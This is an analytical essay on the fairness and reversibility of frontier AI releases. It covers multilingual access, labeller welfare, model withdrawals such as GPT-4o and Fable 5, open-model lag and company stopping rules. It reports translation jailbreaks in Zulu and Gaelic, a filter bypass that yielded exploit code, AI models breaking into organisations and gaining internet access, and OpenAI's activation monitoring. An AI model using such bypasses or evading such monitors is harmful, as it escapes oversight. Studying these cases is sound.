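India has 100 million weekly ChatGPT users out of about 800 million worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. India therefore has 12.5 percent of ChatGPT's users and about 18 percent of the world's people, which is roughly 0.7 of a proportional share. Anthropic found that India accounted for 5.8 percent of Claude use in November 2025, about 0.3 of a proportional share, and ranked 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Price can't explain the whole difference, because the ChatGPT figure counts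 users while the Claude figure counts conversations, and ChatGPT is far better known. Still, the difference suggests that cheap offers spread access.

Those offers don't reach everyone in India equally. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi have about a fifth of India's population but account for more than half of its Claude use. Software tasks make up 45.2 percent of India's use, the highest share of any country. Most of these users probably already had a good job or were studying for one.

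A low price also doesn't help people who lack electricity or an internet connection. JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual e amplia distância* (2026) reports that Microsoft blames the gap in AI use on unreliable power, scarce fast internet and a lack of digital training rather than a lack of interest. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 23 percent of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 94 percent in high-income ones. Even if everyone online in low-income countries used AI, the rate of use there would still be lower than the Global North's today.

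The best models remain expensive. At launch, GPT-6 Astra required at least a Plus subscription, which costs about $20 a month. Income per person is $2,702 a year in India and around $90,000 in the United States, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). A year of Plus would cost 8.9 percent of the average Indian income but 0.27 percent of the American one. OpenAI brought related GPT-6 models to ChatGPT worldwide about five weeks after Astra's launch. Free users lose little by waiting that long, and the delay is fairer in one way because the people who pay the most encounter the new model's faults first.

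Differences in how people use AI may matter more than the wait. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares more than 70 countries by how much computation models use for reasoning per user, a rough sign of how hard the questions are. Leading countries use three times as much per person as lagging ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports a warning from Anthropic's researchers that the advantage of starting early could reinforce itself if using AI well is a skill people build with practice.

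### Safeguards in Zulu and Yoruba

A person can have full access to a model whose safeguards work badly in her language. Developers train models mostly on English text and do much of their safety training in English too. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English, but 53 percent in Zulu and 43 percent in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several less common languages got harmful help with 79 percent of the requests.

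This was mainly a risk to the rest of the world, because anyone can use a free translator. In a 2023 study of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Yue Deng and colleagues also looked at ordinary speakers. People who asked about a sensitive subject without trying to trick the model were about three times as likely to receive harmful content if they used a language with little training data rather than a widely written one.

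The gap has narrowed since. In June 2025 Singapore's AI Safety Institute published a joint exercise in which public bodies from several countries tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards in other languages were generally only slightly weaker than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaks. Neither model was among the strongest of the time, and none of the languages was as rare online as Zulu, so the exercise doesn't show that the 2023 problem is gone.

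Accuracy has improved more visibly. On a professionally translated exam covering many school and university subjects, GPT-4o scored about 62 percent in Yoruba, a language of more than 40 million people in West Africa. A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported about 81 percent in Yoruba and around 90 percent in most of the other languages tested. GPT-5 still gave about twice as many wrong answers in Yoruba as in most of those languages. Accuracy on professional exams in Japanese, which has far more text and richer customers, rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent, according to JC.

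New releases have also reduced the extra cost of using AI in many Asian languages. Developers charge programmers by the token, a fragment of text, and older models split many Asian scripts into very small fragments. With GPT-4, OpenAI's own example sentence took 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati, so a start-up working in Gujarati paid more than five times as much for the same sentence. With GPT-4o, the counts were 24 and 33.

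These improvements support the case for iterative deployment, since each generation worked better in more languages. But they came after release, so speakers of the neglected languages used a worse version in the meantime. Testing in those languages before a launch would cost OpenAI little compared with training a model. In October 2025, OpenAI published its scores for conversations about psychosis and suicide without breaking them down by language, although a large share of its users were not writing in English.

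### The people who read the worst of it

Some of the work that makes releases safer for users harms the people who do it. To build a filter for violent and sexual text, a developer needs thousands of examples that people have read and labelled. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, which gave the job to about three dozen workers in Kenya.

Billy Perrigo described the conditions of workers at Sama, an OpenAI contractor, in *Time* in January 2023, using pay slips, internal documents and interviews. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Workers told him they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. One said he had recurring visions of what he had read. Sama disputed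 parts of this account, saying that the quota was 70 passages, that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour, and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. The workers no longer had to read the passages, but some lost their jobs and others moved to projects that didn't pay the monthly bonus for explicit material. Because they had to choose between harmful work and worse pay, their agreement is weak evidence that the terms were fair.

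The problem went beyond that contract. In 2025 Equidem, a labour rights group, documented about 60 cases of psychological harm among data labellers and content moderators in countries including Kenya, Ghana and Colombia. These workers served various technology companies, so the cases don't all come from frontier AI. Meanwhile, developers have begun to buy more training data from doctors, lawyers and programmers. Mercor, an American company that recruits them, said in 2025 that it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average. The skills differ, but a labeller who reads about child abuse all day risks her health more and earns a tiny fraction as much.

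Condition 15 counts against terms under which workers in Nairobi suffer psychological damage while most of the safety and profit from their work goes to people elsewhere. It doesn't forbid companies to hire people in poor countries, who often want the work. Developers could improve the terms without slowing any release, by setting minimum pay in their contracts, limiting hours on disturbing material and paying for treatment afterwards.

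### Outside the circle of defenders

Restricted releases create another kind of inequality, because someone has to choose who gets access first. The best-known partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing are American companies. Some European defenders have used OpenAI's models, but OpenAI did not name the companies that first tested Astra's full cyber abilities, so outsiders cannot list all the countries that were left out. Most hospitals and banks in Africa, South Asia and Latin America very probably did not get early access.

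Poorer countries face the same cybercriminals as richer ones. Hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. In 2022, ransomware attacks led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency and forced its public health service to take systems offline.

These countries still benefit a good deal when others get early access. A hospital in Dhaka uses Windows, Chrome and Linux too, and it gets the same security fixes as one in Boston if it installs them. But attackers can also study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 hit computers in about 150 countries because their owners hadn't installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier. Places with few technicians and old machines are slower to update, so a burst of published fixes can briefly make them less safe.

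Shared repairs also don't help software that only one country uses, such as a ministry's tax system or a local bank's payment program, so its owners need the tool itself. But the early use of Mythos Preview showed that even well-chosen defenders benefit mainly when they have engineers to act on the findings.

Anthropic and OpenAI can reasonably answer that every additional organisation makes a leak more likely. That is a reason to admit few organisations, but it doesn't justify choosing mostly American ones. Many countries have a national computer emergency response team, and a developer could reserve some early places for teams in poorer countries. Otherwise these teams will depend on open models, which their attackers can also use.

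### Did waiting help?

Europeans have sometimes received AI products later than others because of their privacy laws. Google offered its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but not in the European Union, where Ireland's data protection authority objected that Google had not given it enough information. Google launched it there in July with clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. Anthropic opened its Claude website to Americans and Britons in July 2023 and to the European Union ten months later, though regulation may not have been the only reason.

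The clearest evidence on the harm of losing access comes from Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban. Their output then recovered, while more Italians used tools that get around such blocks. The ban therefore did some short-lived harm, mostly to people who already relied on ChatGPT.

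The delays have done no visible lasting harm to national adoption. In early 2026, according to Microsoft, 30.2 percent of working-age people in Italy used AI, compared with 31.1 percent in Germany, which had no ban. Ireland and France were close to 50 percent by mid-year, according to ETN, far ahead of the United States. These countries differ in many other ways, but a country can evidently face a delay of weeks or months without falling behind.

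It is harder to show that waiting made Europeans safer. They got better information and more control over their data, and because Claude reached them late, they started with a newer model. But once a product had launched in Europe, Europeans usually got its updates too, including the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A staggered release also distributes risk unevenly, which its defenders seldom mention. If a product launches in 180 countries and reaches those with the strictest regulators last, people elsewhere find its faults first. Some of them live in rich countries, but many live where a regulator could not have made Google wait. This resembles Mollen's worry about testing language models where oversight is weak. A developer that wanted a fair trial would start where people can complain to somebody with power before expanding to places where they can't.

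### Who keeps the gains?

People in poorer countries may gain more from each use than people in rich ones. Anthropic estimates that a typical task for which Indians use Claude would take 3.8 hours without AI and takes 14.8 minutes with it, while the world averages are 3.1 hours and 15.4 minutes. Indians thus save about 25 percent more time per task. Because they use Claude so little, however, the total saving per working-age person is much smaller:

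$$\frac{5.8\%}{18.6\%} \times \frac{3.55\ \text{hours}}{2.84\ \text{hours}} \approx 0.39$$

By one estimate, India gets about 39 percent of the average time saving per person from Claude. The estimate combines India's share of Claude use, divided by its approximate share of the world's working-age population, with a comparison of the hours saved per task. It is rough because Claude itself judged from the conversations how long tasks would take. Saved time also isn't the same as income, because a freelance programmer may have to charge less if her clients know she works faster.

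People also use AI differently across countries. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the countries with the lowest GDP per capita than anywhere else, while personal use is highest in rich countries. If chatbots teach well, a pupil in a class of 70 has more to gain from them than one with a private tutor. If they weaken learning, as the ordinary chatbot did in the Turkish experiment, poorer countries will bear more of the harm.

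The risk to jobs currently falls more on rich countries. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that 34 percent of jobs in high-income countries were in occupations exposed to generative AI, compared with 11 percent in low-income countries. But a rich country can usually afford to support people who lose their jobs, and it may be home to the companies that profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the United States collects much of their tax and has many of their best-paid jobs.

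On access alone, the case for wide and cheap release is good. The figures give no reason to think that withholding models from poor countries would have made the distribution fairer, and free plans have reached many people whom paid plans would have excluded. But access isn't enough to meet condition 15, because a free account doesn't provide electricity, make a filter work in Zulu, treat a traumatised labeller or protect a hospital from somebody else's AI agents.

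### A say without an account

Developers have begun to ask people abroad what they think. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. One Nigerian entrepreneur with no savings hoped AI might help him stop living hand to mouth. Anthropic learned far more this way than from a survey of Americans, but it invited only its own users. They had no more say over releases than the participants in earlier consultations.

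Governments are also unequally represented in AI governance. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none. The General Assembly responded in August 2025 by creating a scientific panel and a regular dialogue open to every member state. The panel and the dialogue can advise but cannot delay the release of a model.

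For now, a government's influence over AI deployment depends mostly on where the developers are and how much they would lose by leaving. California and Illinois can make rules for companies that operate there. Italy, a large European market, obtained changes to ChatGPT by blocking it, and India, with its 100 million users, could probably do the same. Haiti could not, because OpenAI would lose very little by leaving. Even Australia, a rich country, had no say in the tests during which OpenAI's models reached non-public data on its government websites.

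## Can a release be undone?

Countries that had no say in a release might accept it more easily if it could be reversed later. Under condition 6, the set-up should be flexible and avoid lock-in, and under condition 16, harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated. Van de Poel uses "lock-in" both for cases where people can no longer easily switch to another technology and for cases where they have stopped considering one.

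His Delft colleague Jan Peter Bergen argues in *Reversible Experiments* (2015) that a technology is reversible only if society can stop developing and using it and can also undo its unwanted consequences. He found that the plan to bury nuclear waste deep underground met neither requirement. Decades of commitments had made it hard to switch to another solution, even though few countries had buried any waste. Burial also leaves the waste radioactive and only contains it.

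Undoing the release of an AI model could mean reversing any of five things: people's access to it, the copying of its weights, the spread of knowledge about how to build it, the habits and institutions that have formed around it, or the injuries it has caused. Some are much harder to reverse than others, ranging from access, which a company can cut off within hours, to deaths, which nobody can reverse.

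### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong filters on cybersecurity requests. It gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

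Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government was worried because researchers at Amazon had found a way around the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

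A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly and completely. OpenAI took about a day to replace the flattering GPT-4o update with the previous version. But withdrawal can be crude. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had to cut off its American customers to comply with an order about foreigners.

The suspension was also an easy case because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The company still objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). After a year of use, the company and its customers would presumably have objected more.

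### Copies and know-how

Switching off a model works only if the developer holds all the copies. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive. Meta asked websites to take the files down, which made them harder to reach, but people who had already downloaded them could keep and share them.

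A developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights can stop offering the file and correct the next model, but it can't make anyone delete the copies they already have or install a safer version.

Nobody can take back knowledge once it has spread, though a rival needs chips and money to use it. Researchers publish their methods and change employers. A release shows competitors that an ability is possible, and they can train their own models on the released model's answers. OpenAI closed the entry its internal model had posted in a public coding contest, but other contestants had already copied the idea.

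### How long a capability stays away

Withdrawing a closed model may achieve less if people can soon download an equally capable one. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in an earlier analysis that covered January 2023 to October 2025.

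If an open model reaches the same level $L$ months after the closed model's release, and the developer withdraws the closed model after $w$ months, the withdrawal keeps that level of capability out of everyone's reach for at most

$$\max(0,\; L - w)$$

months. With $L = 4$, withdrawing a model after three days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, removes its level of capability for nearly four months. Withdrawing it after four months removes nothing, because anyone who wants that level can get it elsewhere.

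The qualifier "at most" is needed because another company may sell an equally good model in the meantime. If that model is hosted, a government or company can switch it off too, but an open model stays available permanently.

The four-month lag is an average based on a lenient criterion. Edwards and Emberson count an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of resampled test results. If they require a higher score, the lag grows to six months. Catching up with a particular model can take longer still. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. An earlier Kimi model had come within two points in January, well within the margin of error, so the date when open models caught up with GPT-5 is uncertain.

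Epoch AI warns that its figure probably understates the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them more aggressively to public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four. But its private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies that can run them badly.

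How far open models trail closed ones also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. Both scored 51 points, still well behind Fable 5's 60.

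Someone deciding whether to withdraw a model needs to know the lag for the dangerous ability in question, not the average lag across many tests. For the behaviour in the Amazon report, the lag was apparently zero. Other models could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, whose developer had published the weights of earlier Kimi models. The suspension removed the world's most capable public model for 18 days but probably did nothing to reduce the danger that prompted it.

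### The model people wanted back

GPT-4o's withdrawal went much less smoothly. After offering the model for 15 months, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period, and that accounts lost the older models as soon as they got GPT-5, with old conversations reopening in a new model.

OpenAI had also replaced the menu of models with software that chose one for each request. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that this disrupted some users' carefully built workflows and that others cancelled their subscriptions in protest. For some users, the loss was more personal. One told Fortune (2025) that it felt like losing "a piece of stability, solace, and love".

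Altman gave way within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes him as saying that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on had been a mistake. On 12 August OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model menu for all paying customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

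This reversal was bad for safety. Kirgis and colleagues had found GPT-4o more harmful than its successor, and bereaved families have blamed it in lawsuits. OpenAI had a less harmful replacement ready but kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months because people were attached to it. Some of them may have been attached to the same warmth and agreeableness that made it risky for others.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It explained that users had originally asked for more time to move creative work to other models, and that many had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since made newer models warmer and let people adjust their tone. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for the retirement, but said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

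The 0.1 percent figure makes attachment to GPT-4o look rarer than it was. If it refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it means about 800,000 people. Most users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, 2 percent of those who could choose it still did so every day.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own versions of the model three days before it was due to be removed from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that programmers could still use the model through the API, so OpenAI had not fully withdrawn it. Some people had switched to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to their complaints. They lost that model too on 11 March, less than four months after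 its release.

By measured capability, users lost nothing when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, already scored higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. People missed GPT-4o's familiar manner of speaking, which no such index measures. This is unfortunate for safety, because a dangerous skill tends to return from another source within months of a withdrawal, while the personality people were attached to doesn't. The company therefore faces most of the drawbacks of withdrawing a model, but society gets only part of the benefit.

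A developer could make withdrawing a model less disruptive by setting an end date at launch and running the old and new versions side by side for a while. Discouraging users from becoming attached to the model would help more, but a company has little commercial reason to make its product easier to leave.

### Habits, software and skills

Lock-in usually builds up from many small decisions. Bergen describes how a technology that gets ahead early can stay ahead, because production becomes cheaper, people learn to use it and expect others to use it, and other products come to depend on it. Each decision is difficult to reverse, and more so when several depend on each other. A school that has stopped setting essays as homework, bought AI tutoring software and let its support teachers go would have to reverse all three decisions to return to its old way of teaching.

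Software can become dependent on a model quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, its early model for writing code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers relied on Codex, and that nobody could repeat the work without it. After protests, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers.

Companies can often switch from one supplier's model to another's with modest software changes. Competition therefore makes any single model easier to give up, but it may make the technology itself harder to give up, since the obvious replacement for one chatbot is another. By Bergen's first test, customers can reasonably leave OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is much less clear that a firm could go back to working without AI.

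Undoing a release would be hardest for a firm whose staff had lost the skills to work without the AI. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had adopted an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, and the system wasn't a language model. But if the doctors did become worse at finding adenomas themselves, switching the AI off would leave patients worse off than if the centres had never adopted it.

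In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial in which 52 programmers worked with an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 percent. The assistant did not make them significantly faster. Those who had asked it to explain things did better than those who let it write the code, so the lower scores aren't inevitable. Like the Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot, many of these programmers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had.

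Neither study followed people for months after the AI was gone, so it is unclear how quickly they would recover. Italian programmers recovered quickly after the 2023 ban, but ChatGPT had been available to them for only four months, so their recovery is weak evidence about people who have relied on AI for longer. People who trained with AI from the start have no earlier skill to return to.

Airlines have had the same problem with autopilots. In 2013 the American aviation regulator advised them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. Hospitals and software firms could likewise have people do some work without AI. They would lose part of the time AI saves, but condition 6 would be much easier to meet. Continuing to train beginners would also make it easier, since a firm that stops hiring junior programmers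 today can't produce experienced ones when it needs them in ten years.

### Who could pay?

Van de Poel took the idea of compensation from the Helsinki Declaration, which requires researchers to compensate and treat people injured in medical studies. A research hospital knows who took part and can usually examine them, but a developer that releases a model to the public often doesn't know who was hurt or how.

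Compensation works reasonably well if the victims are identifiable, the loss has a price and a solvent company is responsible. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The harm came from collecting training data, not from releasing a model, but the settlement shows that a developer can pay a large group of outsiders when they can prove what it took. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company could also add up its repair costs and bill the developer.

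A pensioner defrauded with the help of AI may not know which developer to seek compensation from. The fraudster owes her the money but is hard to find. A fund financed by all the large developers could compensate such victims without deciding whose model was responsible. But it would have to either pay for some frauds that didn't involve AI or require proof of AI use that hardly anyone could provide.

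Harm from a gradual loss of skill is even harder to compensate, because no individual patient could show that a doctor would have noticed her adenoma if the hospital had never bought an AI system, and a pupil can't prove what she would have learned without a chatbot.

There are good reasons to require compensation for a death. The money can support the bereaved and punish carelessness, and the prospect of paying may make a company more careful. But the person who died receives nothing, so a payment can't make it acceptable to have taken a known and avoidable risk with their life. Families may also want an explanation more than money, and confidential settlements like Character.AI's don't provide a public one.

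In a catastrophe, compensation fails on arithmetic alone. The American government values preventing one death at about $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that rate, a million deaths would amount to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times \$13\ \text{million} = \$13\ \text{trillion}$$

which is more than any company is worth. If the company went bankrupt, the victims would have to rely on taxpayers, who had gained little from the risk. If most people died, there would be nobody to pay and hardly anybody to receive it.

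American law partly prepares for nuclear accidents by making operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool if damages exceed that coverage, up to a total of about $16 billion. This commits some money before an accident, but it also caps what the industry owes, and a severe accident could cost far more.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a different approach for AI in 2024. He argued that because nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should impose much higher damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become one. A developer would then, in effect, pay in advance for risks too large to compensate afterwards. The idea is attractive because courts could act on near misses while there is still someone to sue, but they would have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about that. The approach also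 only discourages irreversible harm, so it would not satisfy condition 16 if that harm occurred.

### Keeping mistakes small

Defenders of gradual release can answer that this is why developers should start with few users. If a model has a dangerous fault, it is better to discover the fault among a few thousand users than among a billion. OpenAI has kept the option of limiting a riskier model to trusted users.

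Starting with a small trial is a good way to limit injuries and habits. If a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people will probably harm nobody, while a release to 800 million would harm 8,000. In a small trial, the developer also knows who the participants are, can agree on compensation beforehand and can help them stop. Mythos 5's restricted release had a similar advantage. The government approved its return to a set of American organisations on 26 June, several days before the public regained access to Fable 5.

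But the first stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. A developer can discover within a few days that a model gives bad advice, but it takes longer to discover that people have become attached to it or forgotten how to work without it. OpenAI seems to have understood how attached people were to GPT-4o only when it took the model away. A developer could find this out deliberately by ending a trial after a month and asking participants how they managed without the model.

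Small trials protect much less against the spread of weights and knowledge, because a single thief or rival can spread them. Even if a model has only a hundred trusted users, someone can still steal its weights, and competitors can still learn from its announcement what is possible.

A developer can't partly publish a model's weights, but it can host the model first and publish the weights once the model's abilities are no longer unusual. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, eleven days after Alibaba published a model that scored 145.8. OpenAI could not take its model back, but by this measure it had added little to what anyone could already download. Publishing a model well ahead of every open one would add much more.

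## When does the experiment stop, and who decides?

A developer that can withdraw a model still has to decide when. Van de Poel's condition 3 requires the people in charge to be able and willing to change or stop the experiment, and condition 9 requires it to be clear whose job that is. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work in 2026, so they are evidently able to stop some things, but it is less clear what would oblige them to.

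### How a drug trial stops

Before a large clinical trial starts, researchers write down which results would end it early, such as too many deaths or a benefit so clear that it would be wrong to keep the drug from the control group. A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the sponsor then reviews the results at set times, usually while the sponsor can't see them.

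In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent roughly $800 million, in about 15,000 patients. The committee monitoring the trial found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among those not taking it, a difference that crossed a limit the researchers had set in advance. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so almost immediately.

Formally, such a committee usually only gives advice. But a sponsor that ignored it would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics boards.

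Researchers fix the limits beforehand partly because repeated checks make a false result more likely. If they check a useless drug once, using the customary 5 percent standard, they have a 5 percent chance of seeing an effect that isn't there. If they check five times as the data come in, the chance rises to about 14 percent. Statisticians therefore set much stricter limits for the early checks.

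AI developers face a similar problem when they test a model, adjust it and test it again. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10 percent chance of passing a safety test by luck, and the developer tries five slightly different versions that are all still unsafe. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

A rule written in advance would limit the number of attempts or demand a better score after each failure.

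A medical trial has a control group and a few agreed outcomes, while a chatbot can do harm in hundreds of ways, some of them slow to appear. A developer therefore can't write a complete stopping rule, but it could still set limits for the harms it can measure. OpenAI did something like this in 2019, when it said which findings could change its plans for GPT-2.

### Thresholds with an exit

Capability thresholds are the closest thing developers have to stopping rules. They are levels of dangerous ability at which developers' own policies require stronger safeguards or a halt. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further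 development until it has specified those safeguards.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. On paper, this largely meets condition 9 inside the company. The board committee somewhat resembles a data monitoring committee because its members don't run OpenAI, but they are still its directors.

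The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

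Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not acted as it had hoped, and it doubted that one company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Its main argument was that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley uses numbers to show why a company might not stop alone. If the company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when a competitor does, then by its own estimate stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

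But every developer can believe this about itself. Suppose three companies each put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent if they lead and 60 percent if a rival does, and all three put it at 90 percent if everybody slows down. None of them will stop alone, though all would prefer a joint slowdown. So while the argument gives a single company a decent excuse to continue, it is also a very good reason for a rule that binds them all. Anthropic seems to accept this. Four months after it dropped the pledge, it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments had to play a larger part.

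### What the companies stopped

The first real test of the thresholds came in the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic described its own August measures in a post on August 31. The table lists both companies' main interruptions that year.

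| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Lifted task by task |
| OpenAI, August | The attack, and Astra's possible Critical rating | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| | | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
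| Anthropic, August | Followed its models' break-ins at three organisations | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour in internal tests | That model's planned October release | Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
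| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | First stage of training the next model | At least six weeks |

In every case, the company itself decided to stop and when to resume. No regulator or outside committee ordered any of it.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman explained the August slowdown by saying OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety. Nobody outside OpenAI could check a limit that depends on what the company feels. Axios also reports that Anthropic said the same month that it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Both companies were well informed and faced similar trouble, but they reached different conclusions, as one would expect if neither had agreed on a rule beforehand.

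OpenAI stopped at least part of its Astra work, in line with its framework. It said in August that some training and tests of Astra already met its strictest security requirements, and that a significant number remained paused until they did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, Business Today reported.

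The most useful result of the August pause was a small stopping rule. OpenAI now uses software to monitor every reinforcement learning run and every test with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to prove it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

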